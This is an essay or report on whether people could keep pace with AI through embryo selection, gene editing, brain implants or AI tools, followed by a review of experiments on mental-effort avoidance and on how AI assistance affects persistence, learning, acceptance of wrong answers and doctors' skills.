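### Twenty years before a child can do research

Embryo selection is limited more by the time it takes than by the size of the gain. A child whose parents choose an embryo in 2027 will be nine when a ten-year delay ends, and could begin research in about 2050. Such children would do some of the work only if the delay lasted thirty years, and then only in its last few years. City News Service's *Super babies?* reported in March 2026 that the oldest known children from this kind of screening were just over five, and that there were only hundreds of them because a full cycle costs $50,000 to $200,000.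 If a ten-year delay began today, even the oldest would still be at school when it ended.

Embryo selection would have to be used on an enormous scale to matter. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If 1,000 average couples each used Nucleus's score to choose from ten embryos, four or five of their children would have an IQ above 145, compared with one or two without selection. The world already has about ten million people at that level, and hardly any of them work on AI safety.

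Gene editing could in principle raise IQ more than embryo selection, because parents would not be limited to the embryos they happened to have, but the base-editing experiments of 2026 show how far off this is. A team at Columbia University changed two genes in donated embryos, one affecting cholesterol and the other hemoglobin, and sometimes changed both in the same embryo (Zimmer, 2026). Intelligence depends on thousands of variants. If 10,000 of them had equal effects and together explained 33% of the differences in IQ, each change would add about 0.12 points, and matching the seven points from embryo selection would take around 60 edits. Scientists would also have to know which variants cause the difference and which are only located near one that does. Edited children would still need the same twenty years to grow up.

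Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait but is unlikely to achieve as much. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* explained that many of the genes behind differences in ability act while the brain is first developing, a stage that adult brains have finished.

### Brain implants

An implant would also work in adults, and some people building AI hope implants will help. Elon Musk's company Neuralink presents them as a way to keep pace with AI, according to R&D World. In 2017, Sam Altman guessed that people and machines would merge sometime between 2025 and 2075.

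Neuralink's device records activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns it into commands for a computer. According to the company's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several paralyzed users can control a cursor as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse (8 to 10 bits per second), and some have typed 40 words a minute. This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move, but it would give a healthy researcher roughly what a mouse and keyboard already provide.

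In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support approval. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's trials by then. The new trial is for people with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, and Neuralink did not say how long it would last (Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Merge Labs, a startup that Altman co-founded and OpenAI has invested in, wants to detect brain activity with ultrasound, using proteins that strengthen the signal. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* says the company is at a very early stage.

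Faster connections to computers may also fail to address what limits people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already carry information into the brain very well, and that an implant would beat reading only if it could fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills. Neuroscientists do not know how the brain stores those. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suspected that people are limited by how fast they can think. If so, a faster connection would change little.

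### Yudkowsky and Soares's plan

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They compare the idea to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, they argue, but engineers would build fast cars long before anyone built a fast cyborg horse. Even if a person could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same thousands of times faster with a million computers.

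Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to develop enhancement, but for a different purpose. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that alignment is solvable but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. In most sciences, failed experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but with superintelligence the first failure could kill everyone. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond him might notice their own rationalizations and expect an idea to work only when it would.

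They argue against giving the job to AI because a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and because nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. Enhanced people, they say, would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else. They admit that such a group might try to seize power, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in well-designed institutions.

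The plan needs a long halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many upgraded researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment, and that they could not win a race against an AI industry that was six years from superintelligence. If the first of them began work in 2050 and needed ten years, the halt would have to last until 2060. It would then have lasted slightly longer than the INF missile treaty did. At the present death rate, about two billion people would die before it ended. By the rule of 80 million lives for each percentage point of risk, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 25 points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that, since they think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept the halt only for the sake of future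 generations.

However, the plan would require most people only to live without more capable AI, not to study harder or become cleverer. The objection that people prefer ease therefore hardly applies, while the objection about competition applies fully. The plan does still depend on willingness to do alignment research, because children whose parents chose or edited their genes might grow up to prefer music or medicine.

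Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge how uncertain this is. They have talked to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, and they think narrow AI might speed up the work, but they call enhancement only one of several options worth funding. No method available in 2026 produces people more capable than Einstein, and the gains from choosing among embryos are far too small to do so in one generation.

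### Keeping up by using AI

The rival view is that people can keep up by using AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) said that brain interfaces would let anyone interact with AI seamlessly, and gave the startup's mission as maximizing "human ability, agency, and experience". Even without such an interface, a person with a good AI system can already write software or read a contract in a foreign language. No other method gives such large gains so soon, and these gains grow with every new model.

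Any advantage people gain by working with AI may not last. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* pointed to the idea that each field has a "cyborg period", when a person with AI is better than AI alone. Before it, people are better than AI, and after it, AI does best by itself. In chess, strong players working with programs could still beat programs on their own for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but today a person adds almost nothing. Another commenter expected any kind of enhancement to keep people level with AGI for only weeks or months, because AI would keep improving while brains stayed the same.

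OpenAI itself seems to accept this about superintelligence. It warned in an April 2026 policy report that such systems could outperform the smartest people even when those people had help from AI, according to Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*.

A deeper objection is that people can use a tool without being able to check it. Someone who speaks no Japanese can send a good Japanese letter with an AI translator, but will not notice if the translator has changed a price. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. He added that current methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. If so, AI will help people least with questions that have no clear test, such as whether a new system's motives are what they seem.

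The best reply to this objection is that checking can be much easier than doing. A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, even one that no person could have found. People can also use an older AI that they trust to watch a newer one. But somebody must decide what to prove or watch for. People wrote the scoring rule in Anthropic's experiment with AI safety researchers, for example, but nobody has such a rule for whether a future superintelligence will remain safe.

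### What would count as human capability

OpenAI did not define the "human capabilities" that would allow its limits on AI to rise. Since the purpose of the limits is to keep people in control, the relevant ability is to understand what an AI is doing, spot its mistakes and overrule it. The methods differ in how soon they would help and in whether the ability would belong to the person:

| Method | One-year delay | Ten-year delay | Thirty-year delay | Ability without AI tools? |
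|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and training | Some experts change fields | A new generation of specialists | Whole populations better educated | Yes |
| Drugs and other medicine | Slightly better concentration | Perhaps slower decline with age | Unknown | Yes, as long as the treatment works |
| Embryo selection and editing | None | None, because the children are too young | First adults at work, with modest gains | Yes |
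| Brain implants | Help for some paralyzed people | Perhaps an approved medical device | Unknown | Only if the implant does not rely on outside AI |
| Using AI | Large gains | Large gains, unless AI stops needing people | Probably little human contribution | No |

A limit tied to people's ability without AI would barely move in ten years, because only education would raise that ability much, and it works slowly. To avoid this without letting the limit rise with every new model, regulators could test people with a fixed set of older tools that experts already understand, such as calculators, proof checkers and a model from some years earlier.

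Regulators would also have to decide whose ability to measure. If they used the average adult, the limit could rise only when most people had become more capable, which would depend mainly on the public's willingness to make an effort. If they used the best experts, a few hundred enhanced researchers could raise the limit for everyone, even if the other eight billion people had become no better at understanding AI.

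## Laboratory experiments on whether people avoid mental effort

Psychologists have long assumed that people avoid mental effort when they can. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which says that an animal with two ways to earn the same reward gradually learns to take the one that requires less work. Other researchers extended the law from physical work to thinking. Kool, McGuire and colleagues found no direct test of that extension, so they designed one and reported it in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010).

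### Two decks of cards

In the demand selection task, a person sees two decks of cards on a screen and takes a card from either one, 500 times. Each card shows a number. If the number is blue, the person says whether it is less than five, and if it is purple, whether it is even. Both questions are easy, but switching between them takes effort. In one deck the color stays the same as on the previous card 90% of the time, and in the other only 10%. Nobody tells the participants this, and neither deck pays more.

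The 43 participants took 68% of their cards from the easier deck, and 36 of them favored it. Kool and colleagues could rule out several simpler explanations. Participants expected the session to last an hour whatever they chose, so they had no reason to pick the easier deck to finish sooner. Fourteen people made more mistakes with the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time, so they were not just avoiding errors. Twelve said they had never noticed a difference between the decks, and they chose the easier one 71% of the time.

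Other versions of the task gave similar results. The largest study here is *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, which had 811 participants.

| Study | What made one option harder | Participants | Share of choices for the easier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kool and colleagues, experiment 1 | Switching between number rules | 43 | 68% |
| Experiment 2 | Switching between letter rules | 24 | 64% |
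| Experiment 3 | Switching between number rules | 37 | 63% |
| Experiment 4 | Subtraction that requires carrying | 16 | 73% |
| Experiment 5 | Switching between number rules | 19 | 67% |
| *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* | Switching between number rules | 811 | 65% |

People in these experiments tended to choose the easier option, but they still chose the harder one about a third of the time. In the subtraction experiment, seven of the 16 participants reliably preferred the easier problems, and the other nine had no clear preference. This tendency can also disappear when the two options are close in difficulty. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, which took each person's skill into account, found that participants choosing between similar levels were fairly indifferent overall, and some preferred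 the harder level.

In the study of 811 people, those with a higher IQ avoided the harder option slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). This may be because they noticed the difference in difficulty sooner. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* mentions some evidence that people who notice the difference avoid the harder option more.

Kool and colleagues also tested whether money would change people's choices. In a computer game, players had to either fill or clear a board of 88 squares. Partway through many games, the number of filled squares jumped, which sometimes made the other goal quicker to reach. Unpaid players picked the slower goal 34% of the time at the start of a game, but stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time after such a jump. Paying players one or ten cents for each finished game was enough to outweigh the effort of switching, and the gap shrank from nine percentage points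 to two, too small to distinguish from chance. Ten cents worked no better than one, though only 14 people were in the one-cent group.

### What effort costs in dollars

The card task measures how often people avoid effort, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measures that amount with a method called effort discounting.

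Participants first practiced the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back is easy, because one has to remember only the previous letter. In the 4-back, one has to keep the last four letters in mind and update them constantly. Participants then chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less, starting at $1. If someone took the $1, the next offer for the 1-back was $0.50. If they then preferred the harder level, the offer rose to $0.75. After six choices, with the adjustment halving each time, the offer was close to the amount E at which the person found both options equally good. The cost of the extra effort is then

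2 − E dollars.

Each participant then had to do more rounds of a task for the pay they had chosen. The pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on the score, so expecting to do badly was no reason to avoid the 4-back.

E for the 4-back averaged $0.98 among 25 adults aged 18 to 30, so on average they would give up $1.02 of the $2 to do the 1-back instead. Among 25 adults aged 63 to 88, E averaged $0.40, so they would give up $1.60. This age difference may not be general. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found no significant effect of age on willingness to make an effort overall, though it found some sign of an effect for mental effort in a small number of studies.

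Participants' reluctance to do the task rose with each step in difficulty, even after Westbrook and colleagues allowed for accuracy and speed. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* found the same pattern for both the N-back and understanding speech through noise, so the reluctance is not limited to one tedious memory task. But individuals differed enormously, with some of Westbrook and colleagues' participants taking the easy level at every offer and others always taking the hard one.

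### Whether thinking feels unpleasant

People might choose the easier option without disliking the harder one. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies to find out how effort feels. The studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. On separate items, they rate how hard they had to work and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were. The studies covered 4,670 people and 358 tasks, including sorting sounds, flying a simulated fighter plane and operating on patients.

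For each extra point of effort on a 100-point scale, frustration rose by 0.85 points on average. David and colleagues checked whether 15 features of the people or the tasks changed this, including education, work experience, feedback and freedom to decide how to do the task. The only difference they found was that the link was weaker, though still strong, in studies from Asia. They suggest that long hours of schoolwork might have changed how effort feels there, but also that words such as "effort" and "annoyed" may have different connotations in other languages.

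The researchers conclude that mental effort is "inherently aversive", which goes further than their data. Average frustration was only 34.6 out of 100. They also compared group averages, and they acknowledge that this does not show that a given person feels worse whenever they try harder. Few of the studies tied pay to performance, so people with harder tasks may also have felt underpaid.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*. They argue that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think, and that the studies may not have included any thinking that people began on their own initiative. Someone struggling with badly designed software and someone absorbed in a puzzle might both say they worked hard, but for different reasons. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* supports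 this distinction. It found that effort a task required was associated with negative feelings, and effort people chose to give with positive ones. The pooled data are therefore good evidence that difficult assigned work tends to be frustrating, but much weaker evidence about study that people choose.

### When people value effort

People sometimes want things because they are hard. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) lists twelve theories and findings about this. Shoppers will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made. Donors give more to a charity if raising the money involves a five-mile run rather than a picnic. Many animals will work for food even when identical food is available without effort.

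Seven of the twelve concern how people value a result after they have worked for it. These help explain why someone treasures a degree they struggled to get, but not why they would enroll. The other five are more relevant to whether people would use extra time to improve themselves, because they concern effort that is attractive beforehand or enjoyable while it lasts.

Boredom can also make effort attractive. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them no extra money. Some said they did not want to sit doing nothing, and others found the task interesting or wanted to stay in practice. The task may have been too easy to feel like much effort, and people at home have more entertaining alternatives than an empty screen.

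David and colleagues reply that people do hard things despite the effort, not because of it. A chess player, for example, enjoys winning and feeling competent, and these rewards outweigh the strain of thinking. The two views are hard to tell apart by experiment. A mountaineer who turns down a helicopter ride to the summit may value the effort of climbing or the sense of mastery that only climbing can give. On either view, people will keep doing hard things as long as the accompanying rewards last.

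### Training people to choose harder tasks

If effort regularly leads to a reward, people may come to value the effort itself. Psychologists call this learned industriousness. In early experiments, rats, children and students who had earned rewards for hard tasks later worked harder at unrelated ones.

In the first experiment of *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022), 121 people did a series of memory tasks, and some earned rewards that depended on how much effort they made. The researchers measured effort from the heart and blood vessels, so they could reward people for trying hard whether or not they did well (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025, *The pleasure of effort*). Everyone then chose the difficulty of some mathematics tasks that they knew paid nothing. Those who had been rewarded for effort chose harder tasks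 than the others.

Thomas Goschke, one of the researchers, concluded that people's tendency to avoid challenges may come from what they were rewarded for in the past, according to TU Dresden (2022). If so, schools might be able to prepare people to use a slowdown well. But the researchers only saw the new preference carry over from one laboratory task to another, which is very different from years of learning. David and colleagues also found that effort was just as strongly associated with frustration in university-educated people, who have probably been rewarded more for mental effort than others, and this counts against a strong version of the idea. Training may change what people choose without making the work feel pleasant.

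### Need for cognition

Some people enjoy thinking more than others. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve". Scores are fairly stable over time.

The trait predicts laboratory choices only weakly. In Westbrook and colleagues' study of 50 people, those with higher scores gave up less money to avoid the N-back, but the trait accounted for about 10% of the differences between participants. David and colleagues add that results from different laboratory tests of effort correlate poorly, so someone who avoids effort in one test may not do so in the next. Nobody could use these tests to estimate what share of the population would spend a ten-year delay studying.

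Whether people avoid a hard task also depends partly on how good they are at it. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people preferred the easy task, but some switched to the hard one more often as the reward rose. How much the hard task slowed people down helped predict who switched. If this holds outside the laboratory, practice should make people more willing to keep learning, because a task takes less effort once they are good at it. The first months would then be the hardest.

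### Beyond the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people usually take on hard tasks for a purpose, for status or for the company of others. To test whether people are averse to effort itself, Kool and colleagues deliberately kept such rewards to a minimum in their experiments, which involved switching between number rules. They compare someone solving a crossword to a weight lifter, who is also averse to effort but gets something from it that outweighs the aversion.

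Most of the participants were young people from the University of Pennsylvania and Princeton, two of the most selective universities in the United States. Many had presumably studied hard for years to get in, but they still took two thirds of their cards from the easier deck.

The meta-analysis compared tasks with more and less significance, and tasks that people did alone or together, and found no clear difference. But of its 358 tasks, only 22 affected other people or had any other real outcome, and people did only 43 together. It is therefore weak evidence on how much a serious purpose or good company can offset the burden of effort. Where the studies gave a duration, the tasks lasted 35 minutes on average. With more time, reluctance might fade as people gain skill or grow as the novelty wears off, and we can't tell which from experiments this short.

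The experiments support the premise that people tend to choose the less demanding option when the rewards are equal. They do not support the conclusion that most people would waste the time a slowdown gave them, because participants did not always avoid effort, and a few cents or some earlier training was enough to change their choices. Whether people would waste the time depends on whether a slowdown would change the rewards for learning, and on whether an AI assistant offers the same results for less work.

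Whether effort makes a reward seem more or less valuable may also depend on who gets the reward. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, people who had worked for their own gain valued the reward more afterward, while those who had worked for someone else's gain continued to value it less because of the effort. A citizen who studies to help humanity keep control of AI is working mostly for others' benefit. If the result applies to such study, governments that wanted people to use a delay in AGI to learn would have more success with pay and qualifications than with appeals to the common good.

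## Experiments on what AI help does to effort and learning

Even the easy option in the card and memory experiments took some work. A chatbot can do a whole task, so people who dislike mental effort now have an easier option than any that Kool and colleagues offered. Researchers have begun to test how much people still try and learn when a chatbot is available.

### Ten minutes of help, then none

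Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, paid people online to solve fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right number. After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. Since a wrong guess didn't reduce their pay, Liu and colleagues count skipping as giving up.

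The researchers recruited 1,222 people for three experiments of this kind, each lasting about 13 to 15 minutes. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table gives the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
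|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who could not do fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI became available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. Combining the three experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a modest rise in skipping of about five percentage points after only a few minutes of AI help.

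After the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI.

These results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is harmless, because people chose how to use the AI. The remaining 12%, who ignored it, solved 89% of the problems, far more than the people who had no AI. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, even though a pretest of three easy problems did not show it. Some of the people who asked for answers might likewise have done badly anyway.

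### Using AI when it saves no time

The participants who asked for answers got them quickly, but Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied tasks so simple that a chatbot hardly speeds them up, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. They ran three studies with 2,691 people in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results later.

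In the first study, some people said whether they would use AI for a task, and others did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group expected to use AI 33% of the time, but the second group used it 47% of the time. On the easiest versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. For five of the tasks, including the addition, about 2% of the first group said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it. People may use AI less for such tasks at home, because the study put the chatbot directly below the answer box, and some people tried it out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

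In the second study, people expected AI to save 56 seconds per task. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without it, AI saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easiest versions of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. People predicted their unaided times quite accurately, but tasks took twice as long with AI as they expected, partly because they forgot how long it takes to write a prompt.

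*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 1,237 people, suggests that people use AI despite the small time savings because it makes the work feel easier. AI did not shorten the tasks overall, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder ones. But people who worked with it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. The larger paper found almost the same reduction, 0.62 points, when the researchers decided who used AI. When people decided for themselves, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, perhaps because they turned to it when they found a task hard.

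The third study tested whether using AI makes people more likely to use it again. One group first did two tasks with AI, another did two tasks alone, and a third filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone were no less likely to use AI than those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference came from having used AI. People who had used AI were also more inclined to believe, wrongly, that it was faster.

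### How a habit could form

Taken together, these findings suggest how people could come to rely on AI more and more:

1. AI makes a task feel easier.
2. People mistake the ease for speed and choose AI again.
3. They get used to instant answers, so working alone seems slow and hard.
4. They practice less, and they also don't find out what they can do alone, which makes AI look better still.

Experiments support the first two steps, but only within a single session. Liu and colleagues suggest the other two to explain why people gave up more often, but did not measure either. Nobody has yet followed the same people through the whole cycle.

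A habit that reinforces itself can still level off. Suppose that only the previous task matters, and that people use AI for 44.5% of easy tasks after using it and 27.7% after working alone. Their long-run share of AI use, p, then satisfies

p = 0.445 × p + 0.277 × (1 − p), or p = 0.277 / 0.832 ≈ 33%.

They would settle at using AI for a third of such tasks. Reliance would keep growing only if the two percentages rose with repeated use, for instance because people's skills were fading.

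### Learning a new skill

Most adults have learned fractions, so those experiments mainly test how people use a skill they already have. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They gave 52 experienced programmers two tasks that required Trio, an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

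The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and did not finish significantly sooner. The biggest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how. People also need to be able to find errors to stay in control of AI, and in this experiment AI use reduced that ability.

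Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
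| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The programmers who had the AI do everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked it about concepts, and they scored far lower. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how they worked, so the more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

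Shen and Tamkin found it hard to get people to work without AI. In a pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the next pilot about 25% did, despite stricter warnings, so Shen and Tamkin had to switch to a platform where they could record people's screens.

Other studies tested what people remembered later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. On one task the AI group took 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 for the others. Two days later, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since people seldom remember text they didn't write. A study that Dolan (2026) describes in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* is more worrying because it tested knowledge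 of a subject. College students who used a chatbot to research a presentation remembered significantly less about the topic 45 days later than students who studied in the usual way.

### Accepting wrong answers

People who can't do a task themselves struggle when their AI makes a mistake. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They tested for it in three experiments with 1,372 people.

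The researchers used puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. For example, a patch of lilies doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. Many people say it covered half the lake on day 24, but the right answer is day 47. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

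In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without AI, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

However, accepting AI answers may be quite sensible. If the AI is right on a share q of puzzles, people who have it will solve

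71% × q + 31.5% × (1 − q)

on average, which is more than 45.8% as long as q is above about 36%. Even this sabotaged chatbot therefore raised the average score, and today's models are right far more often. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would solve about 69%.

The average matters less when people have to control an AI, because their job is to catch its few mistakes. On the puzzles the AI got wrong, people did worse with it than they would have done alone. A more reliable AI could make this worse, since people might check it less.

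Rewards helped, as they did in the earlier experiments on effort. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. But they solved only 46% of the puzzles where the AI was wrong, while people with the same rewards and no AI solved 64%. People who enjoy thinking or scored higher on an intelligence test resisted bad advice better, and people who trusted AI more resisted it less.

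### Doctors who had to work without AI

There is much less evidence on whether AI erodes skills that people have had for decades. The best-known study is of colonoscopies at four clinics in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so researchers could see how doctors who were used to AI did without it.

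*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors started using it. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years of experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

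The study was observational, as nobody chose at random which doctors would get used to AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained when the researchers allowed for age and sex, but something other than getting used to AI, such as the season, could still have caused it. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

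The study is harder to interpret because doctors did slightly worse with the AI on than they had before they started using it, although the difference could be chance. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. If they had simply come to depend on the AI, one would expect them to have done better with it than before. Either using AI had made them less attentive even when it was on, or something unrelated had lowered the rate on all days. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

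### When AI improves learning

Whether AI harms learning can depend heavily on its design. In a randomized trial in Turkish high schools, which Dolan also describes, students practiced mathematics without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a tutoring chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with students who practiced without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students with the tutoring chatbot did as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI. Participants' own reports also suggest that hints do less harm than answers, but this trial is much better evidence because the researchers decided which chatbot each student got.

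The tutor prevented the loss, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had ordinary practice. An earlier experiment with beginners, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), had mostly the same result. A day after their training, those who had used an AI code generator wrote correct programs about as often as those who had not (61% and 63%). They did better on questions about arrays, one of the course topics, but the researchers compared many results, so this one difference could be luck.

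Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) mention early signs of real gains in *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In one study people used AI as a partner that gave them feedback, and in another they used its writing as an example to imitate. Both groups did better afterwards, when they worked without AI. In the second study people's writing improved even though they made less effort, which suggests that a good example can save people work that would not have taught them much.

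The longest record of people learning from AI comes from Go, a board game in which computers overtook the best players in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After such programs appeared, the players' decisions became significantly better and they tried more new moves. The study had no comparison group, and players may score well because they have memorized the openings the program rates highly. Still, the professionals clearly did not get worse at Go after machines surpassed them.

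Go professionals can study with a program but must play their matches alone, so they gain nothing by using it in place of their own thinking. Programming contests offer a similar test. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on a practice website where they could use AI freely, and checked who reached two international competitions that forbid it. On the website, two people can submit the same AI-assisted solution even if only one of them has learned anything. Yao's results suggest that people who use AI to support their practice get through the qualifying rounds, while those who use it to replace practice do not. This study is observational too, so it cannot show how much AI changed anyone's skill.

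Learning seems to depend most on whether learners still do the part of the work they are trying to learn. Someone learning to find errors can safely let AI explain a concept, but not find the errors. Whether somebody will test them without AI probably matters too. Results achieved with AI are a poor guide to learning, because people usually do worse once it is gone, as *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found with logic puzzles.

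Students can get around a tutor that withholds answers by opening another chatbot. When Liu and colleagues let participants choose, more than twice as many asked for answers as asked for hints. Schools can control which tools students use in class and set exams without AI. Adults studying on their own during a slowdown would have to resist the easier tool by themselves, unless an employer or a qualification required the skill.

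### Particular skills and general ability

Even if people lose some skills to AI, they may keep their ability to learn new ones. Cash and colleagues distinguish between skills, such as arithmetic or flying an airplane, and basic abilities, such as working memory and attention. They expect people to lose skills that they hand over to AI completely, because skills need practice. They think basic abilities are safer. Years of research on brain training have shown that people get better at the task they practice but hardly at anything else, so giving up a task should not harm their general ability much.

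This argument is plausible but indirect, because people might still lose abilities that are hard to raise. Schooling does seem to raise IQ scores, so if AI did most of a child's schoolwork for ten years, the child might miss some of that gain. Cash and colleagues leave open whether long use, or use in early childhood, could affect basic abilities.

Persistence doesn't clearly belong to either group. If ten minutes of AI help made people less persistent at everything, it would do more harm than the loss of one skill. But Liu and colleagues always tested people on the kind of problem they had just done with AI. Nobody who had used it for fractions was then given a difficult text to read, so the experiments can't show whether people became less persistent in general or only at fractions.

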